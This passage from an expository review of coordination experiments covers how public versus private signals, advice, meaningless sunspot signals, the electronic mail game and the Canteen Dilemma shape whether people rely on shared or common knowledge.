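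Szkup and Trevino then asked 58 further students what they believed. On average, their estimates of *θ* were accurate, but they were too optimistic that their partner would invest when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were vague. Being more certain about *θ* apparently made them more confident in their partner than was warranted. Participants in the threshold game similarly expected more givers once the threshold was public. Szkup and Trevino's *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games* reports a related experiment in which players could buy more precise signals. Those who bought high precision set lower cut-offs than the theory predicts, though people who pay for information may well differ from the rest in other ways.

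Keeping the same partner for 50 rounds could have helped pairs learn to trust each other. But the researchers found similar cut-offs for precise signals when they changed partners every round, so trust between partners is probably not the whole explanation.

### A public and a private number of equal accuracy

These experiments change two things at once when they replace a public signal with private ones. A player no longer knows her exact payoff, and her signal no longer matches anyone else's. If she raises her cut-off, she might simply be cautious about the state. Heinemann and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the state adds to uncertainty about other people and pushes players towards choices that need fewer partners.

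Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, avoided part of this problem by giving every player both kinds of signal at once. They ran 18 sessions in Strasbourg with 288 participants. In each round, two players tried to pick a number close to both a hidden state and the other's pick. Both saw the same public number, and each also saw a private one. Every number could be up to 10 away from the state, so the public and private numbers were equally good guides to it. If players relied more on the public number, it had to be because their partner could see it too.

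Suppose Anna sees a public number of 110 and a private number of 100. Her best guess of both the state and Ben's private number is 105, and she knows his public number is 110. If Ben splits the difference between his two numbers, she expects him to pick 107.5. When accuracy and matching count equally, her best pick is 106.25, halfway between 105 and 107.5. But Ben can reason the same way and move closer to 110, which gives her a reason to move a little further. Each adjustment is smaller than the last, and her pick settles at about 106.7, which puts a weight of two thirds on the public number.

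In general, let *r* be the share of the payoff that depends on matching and *w* the weight the partner puts on the public number. Anna's best weight is then 1/2 + *rw*/2. In equilibrium both players use the same weight, so *w* = 1/(2 − *r*).

The next table gives the average weights on the public number. The later sessions presented the tasks in a different order and left out the version with *r* = 1/4.

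| Share of payoff from matching | Equilibrium | First 12 sessions | Last 6 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

When only accuracy counted, participants gave the two numbers equal weight, as they should. They gave the public number more weight when matching mattered, and 38 percent wrote afterwards, without being prompted, that it was more informative about the other player's decision. But the increase was much smaller than in equilibrium. At *r* = 1/2, the equilibrium weight on the public number is 17 percentage points above an even split. Participants added about seven points in the first set of sessions and three in the second. At *r* = 1/4, they added about two points, compared with seven in equilibrium. The weights did not move towards equilibrium within these tasks.

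Experience with a different task may have helped. Participants in the first set of sessions had already played the version in which only matching counted, where it is easy to discover the use of a public number, while those in the second set played that version last. The order could plausibly explain the difference between seven points and three, although the two sets of sessions also took place a year apart.

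The most surprising results come from the version with *r* = 1, where the state no longer affects the payoff and any number will do as long as both players pick it. The public number is the obvious choice, but participants still gave their private number a weight of 19 to 28 percent, which could only move their choices further apart. In six groups that saw only a public number, pairs averaged 92 points out of 100. When the same groups later received a private number as well, the average was 88, and less experienced participants with both numbers earned only 77. Pairs with only private numbers averaged 10 points, though they could have expected about 33 if each player had entered the number they saw.

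The 2010 version stresses that participants reasoned only a couple of steps ahead. The published article, Cornand and Heinemann (2013), *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information*, concludes instead that participants underestimated how much a public number reveals about a partner's beliefs. Morris and Shin argued in 2002 that people who want to match each other will follow an inaccurate announcement too closely, and so end up further from the truth. Either explanation of participants' behavior makes this concern less pressing, because an inaccurate announcement will mislead people less if they respond to publicity less than equilibrium requires.

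It is unclear whether the extra weight reflects common knowledge. To favour the public number, Anna only needs to know that Ben sees it too, which is second-order knowledge. She would have much the same reason to favour it if Ben did not know that she could see it. Neither this experiment nor the attack games included a condition in which all players saw the same exact number and each knew that the others had seen it, but they lacked common knowledge of that fact.

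## Public advice and meaningless public signals

An announcement about a price or the state of the economy tells people something that affects their pay and shows them that others have heard it too. If an announcement has no bearing on anyone's pay, it can only affect what people expect of one another. A player who cares about money has no reason to respond to it unless she thinks other players will. Such an announcement is therefore a cleaner test of publicity than the loudspeaker in the market game, where a butcher who missed the news had no reason to make hot dogs, whatever he expected the baker to do.

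Experimenters have used both advice on how to play and random signals that economists call sunspots. The name comes from William Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who proposed that solar activity drove the business cycle. Advice is a less pure test than sunspots because a player may follow it simply out of trust in whoever gave it.

### Advice in the minimum-effort game

In a minimum-effort game, each member of a group chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort anyone chose. For example, a book with several authors can't go to the printer until the slowest author has finished.

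Suppose that effort runs from 1 to 7 and that each player earns, in cents,

60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. When all choose the same level, a player who goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20, and one who goes one step higher pays 10 cents and gains nothing. Each of the seven levels is therefore an equilibrium, and everybody prefers the highest.

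This is a stag hunt with more than two options, and coordination becomes much harder as the group grows. If the others choose either 1 or 7, a player should choose 7 only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50 percent. Advice that persuades 85 percent of people is easily enough for a pair, but in a group of eight whose members decide independently, the chance that all seven others follow it is only 32 percent.

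Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had successive generations play a game of this kind. When one group finished, its members left advice for the players who replaced them. The new players either received the advice privately, received it in writing with a copy for everyone, or heard it read aloud as a group. The researchers call the shared written version "almost common knowledge". They had hoped that advice would lead later generations to the efficient outcome, and groups were most likely to reach it when everyone heard the advice read aloud.

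Written copies might fall short because doubts about individual players add up. A player with a copy may suspect that one or two others have not read theirs or will not take it seriously. She could live with that much doubt in a pair, but in a larger group, a little doubt about each person would leave her very unsure of the minimum.

The design does not completely separate publicity from content, though, because the players wrote the advice themselves. A group that did well has good reason to recommend the highest effort, and one that collapsed has good reason to warn its successors against it. If reading the advice aloud gave one generation a slightly better start, the next would receive more encouraging advice, and a small effect of publicity could grow into a large one.

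Devetag and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the advice themselves and keeping its content the same. Their participants played a two-player version for thirteen rounds with changing partners. After a short learning phase without advice, some saw a suggestion to choose the option that leads to the best equilibrium, and the researchers varied what each participant knew about whether others had seen it. Compared with no advice, every form of the advice increased both the choice of that option and the share of pairs who reached the best outcome, even when participants had no information about what others had seen. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, pairs coordinated successfully more often with second-order knowledge than with common knowledge.

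The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a player in a pair needs far less confidence than one in a larger group. She may only need to know that her partner has seen the same suggestion, and she learns this from the message. Common knowledge includes the same assurance, so it is odd that it did worse. The message may have drawn more attention to the partner than the public version did, or the difference may have been due to chance. The advice also helped participants who saw it without any assurance about others. This shows that a recommendation can work partly through its content, although some of those participants may have guessed that everyone was looking at the same screen.

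### A random number for two players

Fehr and colleagues removed the recommendation as well. Their 288 students in Berlin played in fixed groups of six, and the computer formed new pairs within each group in each of 80 rounds. Both players in a pair chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and each earned 200 cents minus one-fiftieth of the squared distance between their choices. Any match therefore earned each player the full 200 cents, whether both chose 13 or both chose 88. At the end, the computer picked ten rounds at random for payment.

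Without any signal, 50 is the obvious choice because it is the safest. A player who chooses 50 earns at least 150 cents whatever her partner does, but a player who chooses 0 could earn nothing.

In most conditions, the computer also drew either 0 or 100 in each round, with equal probability, and gave the players hints about which number it had drawn. Each hint was also either 0 or 100. Neither the draw nor the hints affected anybody's earnings, and participants had to answer a question about this correctly before they could begin. The conditions differed in whether both players in a pair saw the same hint and knew that they did.

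The table shows what the groups were doing by the end. A group counts as settled if at least four of its six members used the same rule, give or take three points, in rounds 70 to 79. The last column gives average earnings in cents per round over the whole experiment.

| What each player saw | Groups | Settled on 50 | Let signals decide | Not settled | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6 | 6 | – | 0 | 199 |
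| Private signal, same as the partner's 62.5% of the time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| Private signal, same as the partner's 90.5% of the time | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 189 |
| The drawn number itself, with 90% probability | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 191 |
| One public signal | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 195 |
| One public and one private signal | 12 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 190 |
| Two public signals | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 195 |

With a single public signal, all six groups ended up choosing whichever number the signal showed, 0 or 100. Half of them had settled on this by about the fifth round. In the last ten rounds, choices were on average 49.8 points away from 50, out of a possible 50. Players gave up the safest choice, 50, for the two riskiest because they both saw the same random signal.

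Groups with a public signal earned slightly less overall than groups without a signal, because they took longer to settle. The groups without a signal were already earning almost the maximum by choosing 50. Publicity can therefore change what people do even when they could have coordinated without it.

A wish to please the experimenters can't by itself explain why participants kept following a public signal but dropped a private one. It may have led them to follow the hints at first, since the instructions spent several paragraphs explaining the hints, which might have suggested that players ought to use them. But participants with private signals also received hints of 0 and 100 with an explanation of where they came from, and when these hints often disagreed, every group learned to ignore them.

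### Signals that are almost public

Private signals should have no influence at all in this game, according to the theory, unless they always agree. Suppose that Anna's and Ben's signals match with probability *q*, and that Ben chooses *m* after seeing a 0 and 100 − *m* after seeing a 100. Because losses grow with the square of the distance, Anna does best by choosing the average of what Ben might do. When she sees a 0, that is

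*qm* + (1 − *q*)(100 − *m*).

If the signals always match, *q* is 1 and her best choice is *m*, whatever *m* is, so any rule works as long as both follow it. If *q* is even slightly below 1, her best choice is a little closer to 50 than Ben's, his best reply is a little closer still, and the only rule both would stick to is always choosing 50.

How fast players should reach 50 depends on *q*. Suppose Anna sees a 0 and expects Ben to follow his signal exactly. If their signals match 62.5 percent of the time, her best choice is 37.5. If she expects Ben to reason the same way, her best choice rises to about 47, so two steps of reasoning take her nearly to 50. When the signals match 90.5 percent of the time, the first three steps take her to 9.5, about 17 and about 23, and many more steps remain.

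The groups' behavior was largely consistent with people reasoning only a step or so ahead. All six groups with the less reliable match settled on 50. With the more reliable match, two groups settled on choosing 10 after a 0 and 90 after a 100, which is almost exactly the best reply to a partner who follows the signal. Fehr and colleagues point out that players had little to gain from thinking further when signals matched 90.5 percent of the time. Two players who both followed their signals could expect €1.81 each, and a player who worked out the best reply could expect €1.83. With the less reliable match, the figures were €1.25 and €1.53.

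In another condition, each player saw the drawn number with 90 percent probability and otherwise saw nothing. The researchers describe this as a case of common *p*-belief with *p* = 0.9, since a player who saw the number could be 90 percent sure that her partner had seen it, and so on for their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Two groups followed the number and four chose 50.

Following the number would have cost very little here. If both players in a pair follow the number when they see it and choose 50 when they don't, they earn an average of 195 cents in rounds when a given player sees it. That player could gain only half a cent more by adjusting her choice. Yet three of the four groups that chose 50 settled on it by the second round, and the fourth by the seventh, so they had little time to learn from bad experiences. Players who saw nothing still had to choose something, which may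 have kept 50 in everybody's mind. But groups whose members always saw a private signal, with a 90.5 percent chance of a match, were just as divided.

Fehr and colleagues conclude that a signal's influence rises continuously with the chance that the partner receives the same one. On average, however, choices were 2.5 points away from 50 when the signals matched 62.5 percent of the time, 17 points away at 90.5 percent and 47 points away when the signal was public. About two thirds of the rise between 62.5 and 100 percent came in the last quarter of that range, which looks more like a jump near full publicity than a steady climb. The shape of the curve remains uncertain because each condition had only six groups, and individual groups tended toward one outcome or the other.

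The experiment also can't show that common knowledge caused the jump. The signals were equally meaningless in every condition, so their content can't explain the difference. But a player with a private signal had a real chance of facing a partner who had seen the opposite number, which is itself a reason to hedge. Like the attack games, this experiment had no condition in which both players always saw the same number but lacked common knowledge of it.

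### A public signal with a rival

When players received a private signal alongside the public one, in theory they should have ignored it. Many did not, and this made coordination considerably worse. Partners' choices were within one point of each other 55 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the public signal was the only one. Five of the twelve groups followed the public signal exactly. Two settled on 25 after a public 0 and 75 after a public 100, one chose 50 regardless, and four never settled by the researchers' criterion.

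A change in the private signal moved the average choice by only 9 points. The larger problem was that the public signal had less effect when there was also a private one. Switching the public signal from 0 to 100 moved choices by 61 points, compared with 93 when it was the only signal.

Players had trouble combining a signal that both could see with one that each saw alone. When both signals were public, all six groups quickly learned to choose the average of the two, which was 50 when the signals disagreed. Participants in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment made a similar mistake when they gave weight to a private number in a pure matching task, so the problem is probably not peculiar to one laboratory.

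The 25/75 rule is surprising because no signal ever pointed to either number. Fehr and colleagues explain it as a form of insurance. In the first round, 43 percent of players followed the public signal and 32 percent chose 50. After a public signal of 0, a player who chose 25 therefore lost at most 12.5 cents when paired with someone who chose 0 or 50. Players partly hedged against one another in this way even though the signal was perfectly public, and some groups then stayed with the compromise.

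### What the signal has to mean

A public signal is useful only if people know how others will respond to it. A 0 or a 100 is easy to interpret because players can also choose those numbers. If the computer had shown red or blue instead, both players would have known that they had both seen the same colour, but not which number to choose. They would have needed some history together before they could use the colour to coordinate. Lewis's conditions for common knowledge likewise depend on people interpreting a remark in the same way.

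The best evidence that meaning matters comes from an earlier market experiment, Duffy and Fisher's *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005). It gave the first direct evidence that traders can coordinate on a random announcement, but they did so only when they had a common understanding of what the announcement meant. Fehr and colleagues note that participants in this and most other early experiments had also had some training in following the signal. In a 1993 experiment, participants learned to base their price forecasts on an informative signal and kept using it after it stopped being informative. Such training gives participants past experience with the signal, which makes it harder to say how much publicity contributes by itself. The Berlin groups needed no training, but no condition in that experiment replaced the numbers with neutral symbols, so it cannot show how much the numbers' meaning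 contributed to their success.

Duffy and Fisher also found that the announcement's effect depended heavily on the type of market. In a call market, which collects all orders and then sets a single price, traders could not see one another's orders, and they always coordinated on the announcement. In a double auction, where they could watch bids and offers arrive, they did so only occasionally. A likely reason is that visible bids are also public information, and are a better guide than a random announcement to what other traders are about to do.

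All the matching outcomes in the Berlin game paid the same, so a well-coordinated pair lost nothing by following the signal to 0 or 100. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) used a model economy in which some stable outcomes paid more than others. Some groups still followed meaningless announcements back and forth between a good outcome and a bad one, regularly giving up money to stay coordinated. Others appeared to settle on one of the two and ignore the announcements.

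Two other experiments that Fehr and colleagues review suggest that meaningless signals influence people only in some situations. In a bank-run game, random announcements affected behaviour only when the most profitable choice was also risky. In another game, participants could ignore the signal and reach an outcome that was both the most profitable and the safest, and there was no evidence that they coordinated on the signal. People seem to rely on a meaningless announcement when they have no better way to predict each other.

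### A soap opera in a Mexican village

Outside the laboratory, *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias 2019) compared public and private versions of a 57-minute audio soap opera about violence against women in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca. Part of the village could hear the broadcast from a loudspeaker on the town hall, and randomly chosen households there were invited to listen together in a nearby cafeteria. Hills blocked the sound elsewhere, and randomly chosen households there heard the same programme at home on a CD, with hints that nobody else had received it. Over the next few days, 340 people answered a survey. Compared with the CD group, those invited to the cafeteria thought the community rejected such violence more strongly, by 0.65 standard deviations. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to say they would intervene or call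 the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group, but they were more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. The CD had no detectable effect compared with no programme, although only 59 people were in that group. People who were within the loudspeaker's reach but not invited to the cafeteria perceived stronger rejection of violence than those who got no programme, but were about as willing to sign the petition.

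Everyone heard the same script, so its content can't explain the difference in results between the cafeteria and the CD. Geography might explain it, because only the invitations were random, and the hills determined who could receive the public version. Arias found the two areas similar on a range of household characteristics, but they could still differ in attitudes that nobody had measured beforehand. Only about one in four invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria, and those who went could talk about the programme afterwards, which may have changed their views even without common knowledge. Apart from the petition, the results also rely on what people told an interviewer. People who knew that their neighbours had heard the programme may have learned what they were supposed to say, and Arias accepts that the survey can't show whether anyone behaved differently at home.

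## Games in which knowledge is deep but never common

The role-play experiments stopped at three or four layers of knowledge because a sentence with more layers is almost impossible to follow. Knowledge can go much deeper without such sentences. Two people can confirm every message they receive from each other, so that each delivery adds a layer. Or an experimenter can give each person one piece of information that limits what the other can have seen, and leave them to work out the rest. Neither method produces common knowledge, however many layers it adds. If people need common knowledge to coordinate, they should be as cautious in these situations as people who know hardly anything about each other's knowledge.

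### The coordinated attack

Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy town. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger on the way.

Anna sends Ben a message that she wants to attack at dawn. Even if Ben gets it, Anna does not know that he has, so she cannot count on him. Ben sends a confirmation. If it arrives, Anna knows that he got her message, but Ben does not know whether his confirmation arrived, and without it Anna might stay in camp. She can confirm the confirmation, but then she can't tell whether that message arrived.

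No number of messages can make the generals' attack safe. Bolander and colleagues set out the proof for two hikers who text each other about bad weather, and it works the same way for generals. Suppose seven were the smallest number of delivered messages that made the attack safe. Whoever sends the seventh message cannot tell whether it arrives. For all the sender knows, only six have got through, and six are not enough. The sender should therefore stay in camp even if the seventh message does arrive, so seven messages don't make the attack safe. The same argument works for any other number.

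"Safe" here means that neither general runs any risk of attacking alone. Real generals accept some risk, so an attack may still be worthwhile even though the argument so far shows that they can't be certain of attacking together. If 1 percent of messengers fail and both generals attack as soon as they know of the plan, Anna attacks alone only 1 percent of the time.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, added payoffs to the problem and a probability that each message gets lost. The version described here comes from Strzalecki (2014), *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only Anna learns which. If the enemy is weak, her computer automatically emails Ben's computer. His computer confirms the email, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with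 probability *ε*. The generals cannot influence the exchange. Each sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, and then decides whether to attack.

When the enemy is weak, the payoffs are as follows, with Anna's first in each cell.

| | Ben attacks | Ben stays in camp |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Anna stays in camp** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

When the enemy is strong, anyone who attacks loses 2 whatever the other does, and anyone who stays in camp gets 0.

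If the generals had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, the game would be a stag hunt. Attacking is worthwhile for Anna when the chance that Ben attacks is above two thirds.

Suppose instead that she has sent a message and received no reply to it. Either her message got lost, which has probability *ε*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *ε*)*ε*. The chance that her own message was the one that failed is therefore

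*ε* / (*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*ε*) = 1/(2 − *ε*).

When a player gets no reply, the chance that their own message was lost, rather than the reply, is always more than one half, because a reply can get lost only if the message before it got through. The chance is about 52.6 percent if 10 percent of messages fail, and about 50.3 percent if 1 percent fail.

The rest of the argument goes up one message at a time.

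- **Anna knows that the enemy is strong.** She stays in camp.
- **Ben has received nothing.** Either the enemy is strong, or the enemy is weak and the first message got lost. The chance that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + *ε*), which is about 99 percent if 1 percent of messages fail. He stays in camp.
- **Anna knows that the enemy is weak, but has had no reply.** More likely than not, Ben has received nothing and will stay in camp. She needs a two-thirds chance that he will attack and has less than one half, so she stays too.
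- **Ben has received one message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more.** More likely than not, his confirmation got lost, and Anna is in the position just described. He stays in camp.
- **Anna has received one confirmation and answered it, but has heard nothing more.** More likely than not, her answer got lost, and Ben is in the position just described. She stays in camp.

The same reasoning applies at every later position, so neither general ever attacks. If 1 percent of messages fail and the enemy is weak, an average of 99 messages get through before the exchange stops. This gives the generals about as many layers of knowledge that the enemy is weak, but they behave as if nobody had sent a message. In terms of common *p*-belief, they don't attack because their confidence falls below one half at the last layer, however many layers of certainty come before it.

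### What perfect reasoning costs

The generals would do far better if each attacked as soon as he or she knew that the enemy was weak. If 1 percent of messages fail, this rule gives Anna 0.97 on average and Ben 0.99 when the enemy is weak, whereas the equilibrium gives them both nothing.

They can't stick to this rule because each can always gain a little by being more careful. If Anna waits for one confirmation, her average rises from 0.97 to about 0.98. Ben then gains about a hundredth of a point by waiting for a second message, which gives Anna a reason to wait for another confirmation. These changes continue until neither attacks. If they could commit to attacking after ten delivered messages, they would still attack together about 90 percent of the time.

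The result also depends on the payoffs, because a failed attack must lose at least about as much as a successful one gains. If attacking alone lost only half a point, Anna would need only a one-in-three chance that Ben would join her. After an unanswered message, that chance is almost one half, so both generals could profitably attack as soon as they knew that the enemy was weak. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) adds that Rubinstein's original payoffs allow a second equilibrium, in which both players take the risky action whatever the situation. This equilibrium disappears if the risky action loses money in the bad situation even when both players take it, as it does here.

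Other changes to the game make less difference. According to *Faulty Communication*, players still fail to coordinate when messages are timed more realistically, or when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

### Lost messages and late ones

A message that is certain to arrive, but at an uncertain time, also fails to create common knowledge in the strict sense. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, give the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds, between people who can't tell when it was sent. After two seconds the sender knows that it has arrived. But the receiver may have only just got it and may think it was sent one second ago, so he can't yet be sure that the sender knows. Each further layer of knowledge takes more time, so the layers are never all in place. By this standard, even two people who look each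 other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because neither can be sure exactly when the other's brain registers it.

Gonczarowski and Moses regard this as a fault in the definition. They propose that a message that always arrives is common knowledge between the sender *as she sends it* and the receiver *as he receives it*. In their version of the generals' problem, an emissary leaves at around noon and takes between one and two hours, and each general needs an hour to prepare for an attack at sundown. The first general can begin preparing without risk when the emissary leaves, and the second can do so when the emissary arrives.

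Their definition doesn't solve the problem in the electronic mail game, where messages may never arrive. It does help with the experiments on public announcements. People hear a loudspeaker at slightly different times, but that gives nobody a reason to hesitate, whereas doubt about whether everyone heard it would.

### Laboratory tests of the electronic mail game

Rubinstein doubted that people would behave as the equilibrium requires after a long exchange of messages. In a passage that Strzalecki quotes, he attributed the paradox to the fact that "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

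The experimental evidence supports him only at first. Strzalecki reports that participants in the experiment coordinated once they had received a certain number of messages. When they played again, they needed more messages before they would attack, and after several repetitions they could no longer coordinate. Camerer, in *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), treats the game as one of several in which more steps of reasoning leave players with less money.

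Strzalecki explains the early success by limited-depth reasoning. Suppose the least thoughtful general attacks whatever happens, and every other general expects a partner who thinks one step less. A general who thinks one step ahead attacks as soon as he learns that the enemy is weak. If Anna thinks two steps ahead, she expects Ben to attack once he gets the news, so she waits for him to confirm that he has it. If Ben thinks three steps ahead, he expects her to wait, so he waits for a second message showing that his confirmation arrived. Generals who think more steps ahead wait for more messages, but always a finite number.

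Strzalecki proves that the same finite number of messages can be enough for every player to attack, however deeply some of them can think, if the deep thinkers believe that most others are simpler. If Anna thinks that three quarters of generals would attack on hearing the news, she should attack as soon as she has one confirmation. She may understand the whole induction, but it isn't a good guide to what Ben will do.

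The later breakdown could have come from participants reacting to losses, without learning to reason by induction. Suppose everybody attacks after receiving at least five messages. When Ben receives exactly five, more than half the time his last confirmation has been lost, so Anna has received only four and stays in camp. After losing money this way, he may wait for six. Anna then runs the same risk when she receives exactly five, so she may start waiting for six as well. If this continues, the required number rises until no exchange is long enough, even though nobody has thought more than one step ahead. In the letter game of Cabrales and colleagues, players who had tried the joint option and earned nothing also ended up playing safe, and they showed no sign of having reasoned through the full induction.

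Another laboratory test gives less support to the idea that messages help. Binmore and Samuelson (2001) predicted that players would pay attention to messages if sending them was optional or cost something. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several such versions in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* and found little evidence for the prediction. Some results contradicted it.

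A single layer can clearly matter. Bosworth (2016), in *The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination*, used a modified stag hunt to vary what players knew about their partners' expectations. Players were most willing to take the risk when they believed that others expected them to take it. Learning that others thought them unlikely to take it had no effect compared with learning nothing. People seem to treat silence about a partner's expectations much like bad news, which would explain why a first confirmation is so valuable, but not whether a tenth would be.

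### The Canteen Dilemma

Bolander and colleagues designed a game that creates deep knowledge without messages. Two coworkers travel to work on buses that arrive ten minutes apart, with the last arriving at 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices.

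If Anna arrives at 8:50, she is in time for coffee, but Ben could arrive at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both of them are in time, because Ben must have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that he knows this, and if she arrives at 8:20, she knows that he knows that she knows. Each earlier bus adds a layer of knowledge, but no bus is early enough to make it common knowledge that both are in time.

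In the main experiment, 680 people recruited through Mechanical Turk played up to ten rounds in fixed pairs. Each player started with a $10 bonus. In every round, each player chose the canteen or the office and then stated how certain they were that their colleague had made the same choice. The game deducted a penalty that depended on both answers. The table shows the penalties for three of the five levels of certainty.

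| Stated certainty | Both in the canteen | Both in their offices | One in each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | $0.69 | $1.39 | $1.39 |
| Somewhat certain | $0.29 | $0.58 | $2.77 |
| Very certain | $0.01 | $0.02 | $9.21 |

Going to the canteen at 9:00 or later brought the same penalty as missing each other.

### Why only the office is safe

If both players go to the office every morning and say that they are very certain, each loses two cents a round. After ten rounds each has $9.80 left, and no other plan guarantees as much.

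To see why, suppose a plan sends Anna to the canteen when she arrives at 8:10. Ben might arrive at 8:20, so he has to go to the canteen at 8:20 or they may miss each other. When Ben arrives at 8:20, Anna might be arriving at 8:30, so she has to go at 8:30 as well. The same reasoning applies at 8:40 and 8:50, and finally at 9:00, when the canteen is forbidden. So any plan that sends anyone to the canteen includes a pair of arrival times at which the two miss each other.

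An earlier cut-off only moves the risk of missing each other to earlier arrival times. If both players go to the canteen if they arrive before 8:30 and to the office otherwise, they miss each other when one arrives at 8:20 and the other at 8:30, although both have plenty of time for coffee.

The main alternative is to use the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00. The players then miss each other when one arrives at 8:50 and the other at 9:00, which happens on one morning in six, according to Bolander and colleagues. If both players always say that they are very certain, this plan costs an average of $1.54 a round. Players who admit to being very uncertain when they arrive at 8:50 or 9:00 would lose only about 41 cents a round and finish with around $5.90, still well short of $9.80.

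### What people did

The Mechanical Turk players finished with an average bonus of $2.36. More than half of them lost everything, and only 46 of the 340 pairs completed all ten rounds with money left. The other 122 of the 802 participants were Danish students taking artificial intelligence courses, who played up to 30 rounds with an imaginary $30. Fewer of them went bankrupt (18 percent in one class and 31 percent in the other), but they also kept only about a quarter of their starting money.

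About 90 percent of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met there more than 86 percent of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, they missed each other almost half the time.

Play barely changed over the rounds, and no group settled on the office plan. After missing their colleague once, Mechanical Turk players chose the canteen a little less often, but this did not help because the next miss tended to happen at an earlier arrival time.

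After the game, the researchers asked participants to imagine they could have agreed with their colleague on a time when it was safe to go to the canteen. About three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50. Fewer than 4 percent gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 percent said it would be common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00, but someone who arrives at 8:10 can be sure of only four layers of knowledge.

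Bolander and colleagues call this "the curse of shared knowledge". They suggest, as a plausible conjecture, that a few layers of shared knowledge give people the illusion of common knowledge, so people overlook a real risk.

They also ran a small version with 12 students to check whether people's earlier choices came from a liking for coffee or from doubt that others had read the same rules. Each student in a pair received a card between 2 and 10, always one apart from the partner's, and chose a white stone worth $2 or a black one worth $1. White was allowed only if both cards were below 9, and students who chose different colours lost everything they had won so far. An experimenter read the rules aloud and showed them on a projector. Almost everybody chose white with a 6, and about 20 percent did with an 8, the equivalent of arriving at 8:50. In interviews afterwards, most said that some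 number was low enough to make white completely safe.

### The canteen as the better reply

The office plan is safe only if both players follow it. If Anna goes to the office at 8:20 and says she is very certain, but Ben does what nearly everyone does at that hour, she loses $9.21 in one morning. They have no way to agree on the plan beforehand.

Given how people actually played, she should choose the canteen if she arrives at 8:40, as 90 percent of players did. Ben is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30, when well over nine in ten players went to the canteen, or at 8:50, when about half did, so he is in the canteen roughly seven times in ten. If she says that she is very uncertain, the canteen costs her an average of about 90 cents and the office costs $1.39. Stating greater certainty would not make the office cheaper, because Ben will probably not be in his office.

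More surprisingly, the canteen is also the better choice at 8:50. Ben is then in the canteen about 45 percent of the time, so choosing it costs about $1.07 on average, again compared with $1.39 for the office. Under the penalty table, a player who says that she is very uncertain pays $1.39 for choosing the office, whatever her colleague does. If she chooses the canteen, she pays half as much if he is there too and $1.39 if he is not. Before 9:00, the office is the better choice only if she is at least about 72 percent sure that her colleague will be in his office.

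This also weakens the argument that careful players should reason backward from 9:00 to the office plan. Bolander and colleagues argue that someone who arrives at 8:50 should choose the office because the penalty for missing a colleague is so large, that 8:40 then becomes unsafe too, and so on back to the earliest bus. But suppose that Anna arrives at 8:50 and expects Ben to go to the canteen if he arrived at 8:40 and to his office if he arrives at 9:00. She has an even chance of missing him whichever she chooses, and meeting him in the canteen has the higher payoff. She should therefore choose the canteen, and the argument fails at its first step. Always going to the canteen before 9:00 is thus also an equilibrium, although its average payoff is lower than the office plan's. This doesn't affect the paper's formal proof, which concerns the best plan for two players who both follow it.

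The electronic mail game does unravel, because a general who stays in camp gets zero whatever the other does. In the Canteen Dilemma, no choice is safe for a player acting alone. This difference could also explain why experience had different effects in the two experiments. A general who has attacked alone can protect herself by waiting for more messages, but a player who has missed her colleague at 8:50 isn't protected by going to the office at 8:40, because she will then miss the colleagues who go to the canteen.

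Some of the students with the cards saw this. One thought that "black is dangerous because if one person plays black, you lose everything". Another knew that always choosing black would be safe for a pair but said, "You'd have to be able to communicate with your partner." Both knew of a safe plan but could not count on the other person to follow it, so neither was confusing shared knowledge with common knowledge.

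### How much of the reading survives

Most of the canteen choices are therefore poor evidence of an illusion, since a player with no illusions would have made them too. The certainty ratings are better evidence. A Mechanical Turk player who always answered "very uncertain" could never have lost more than $1.39 in a round. The average penalty was higher, at $1.59, mainly because players were too sure of their colleagues.

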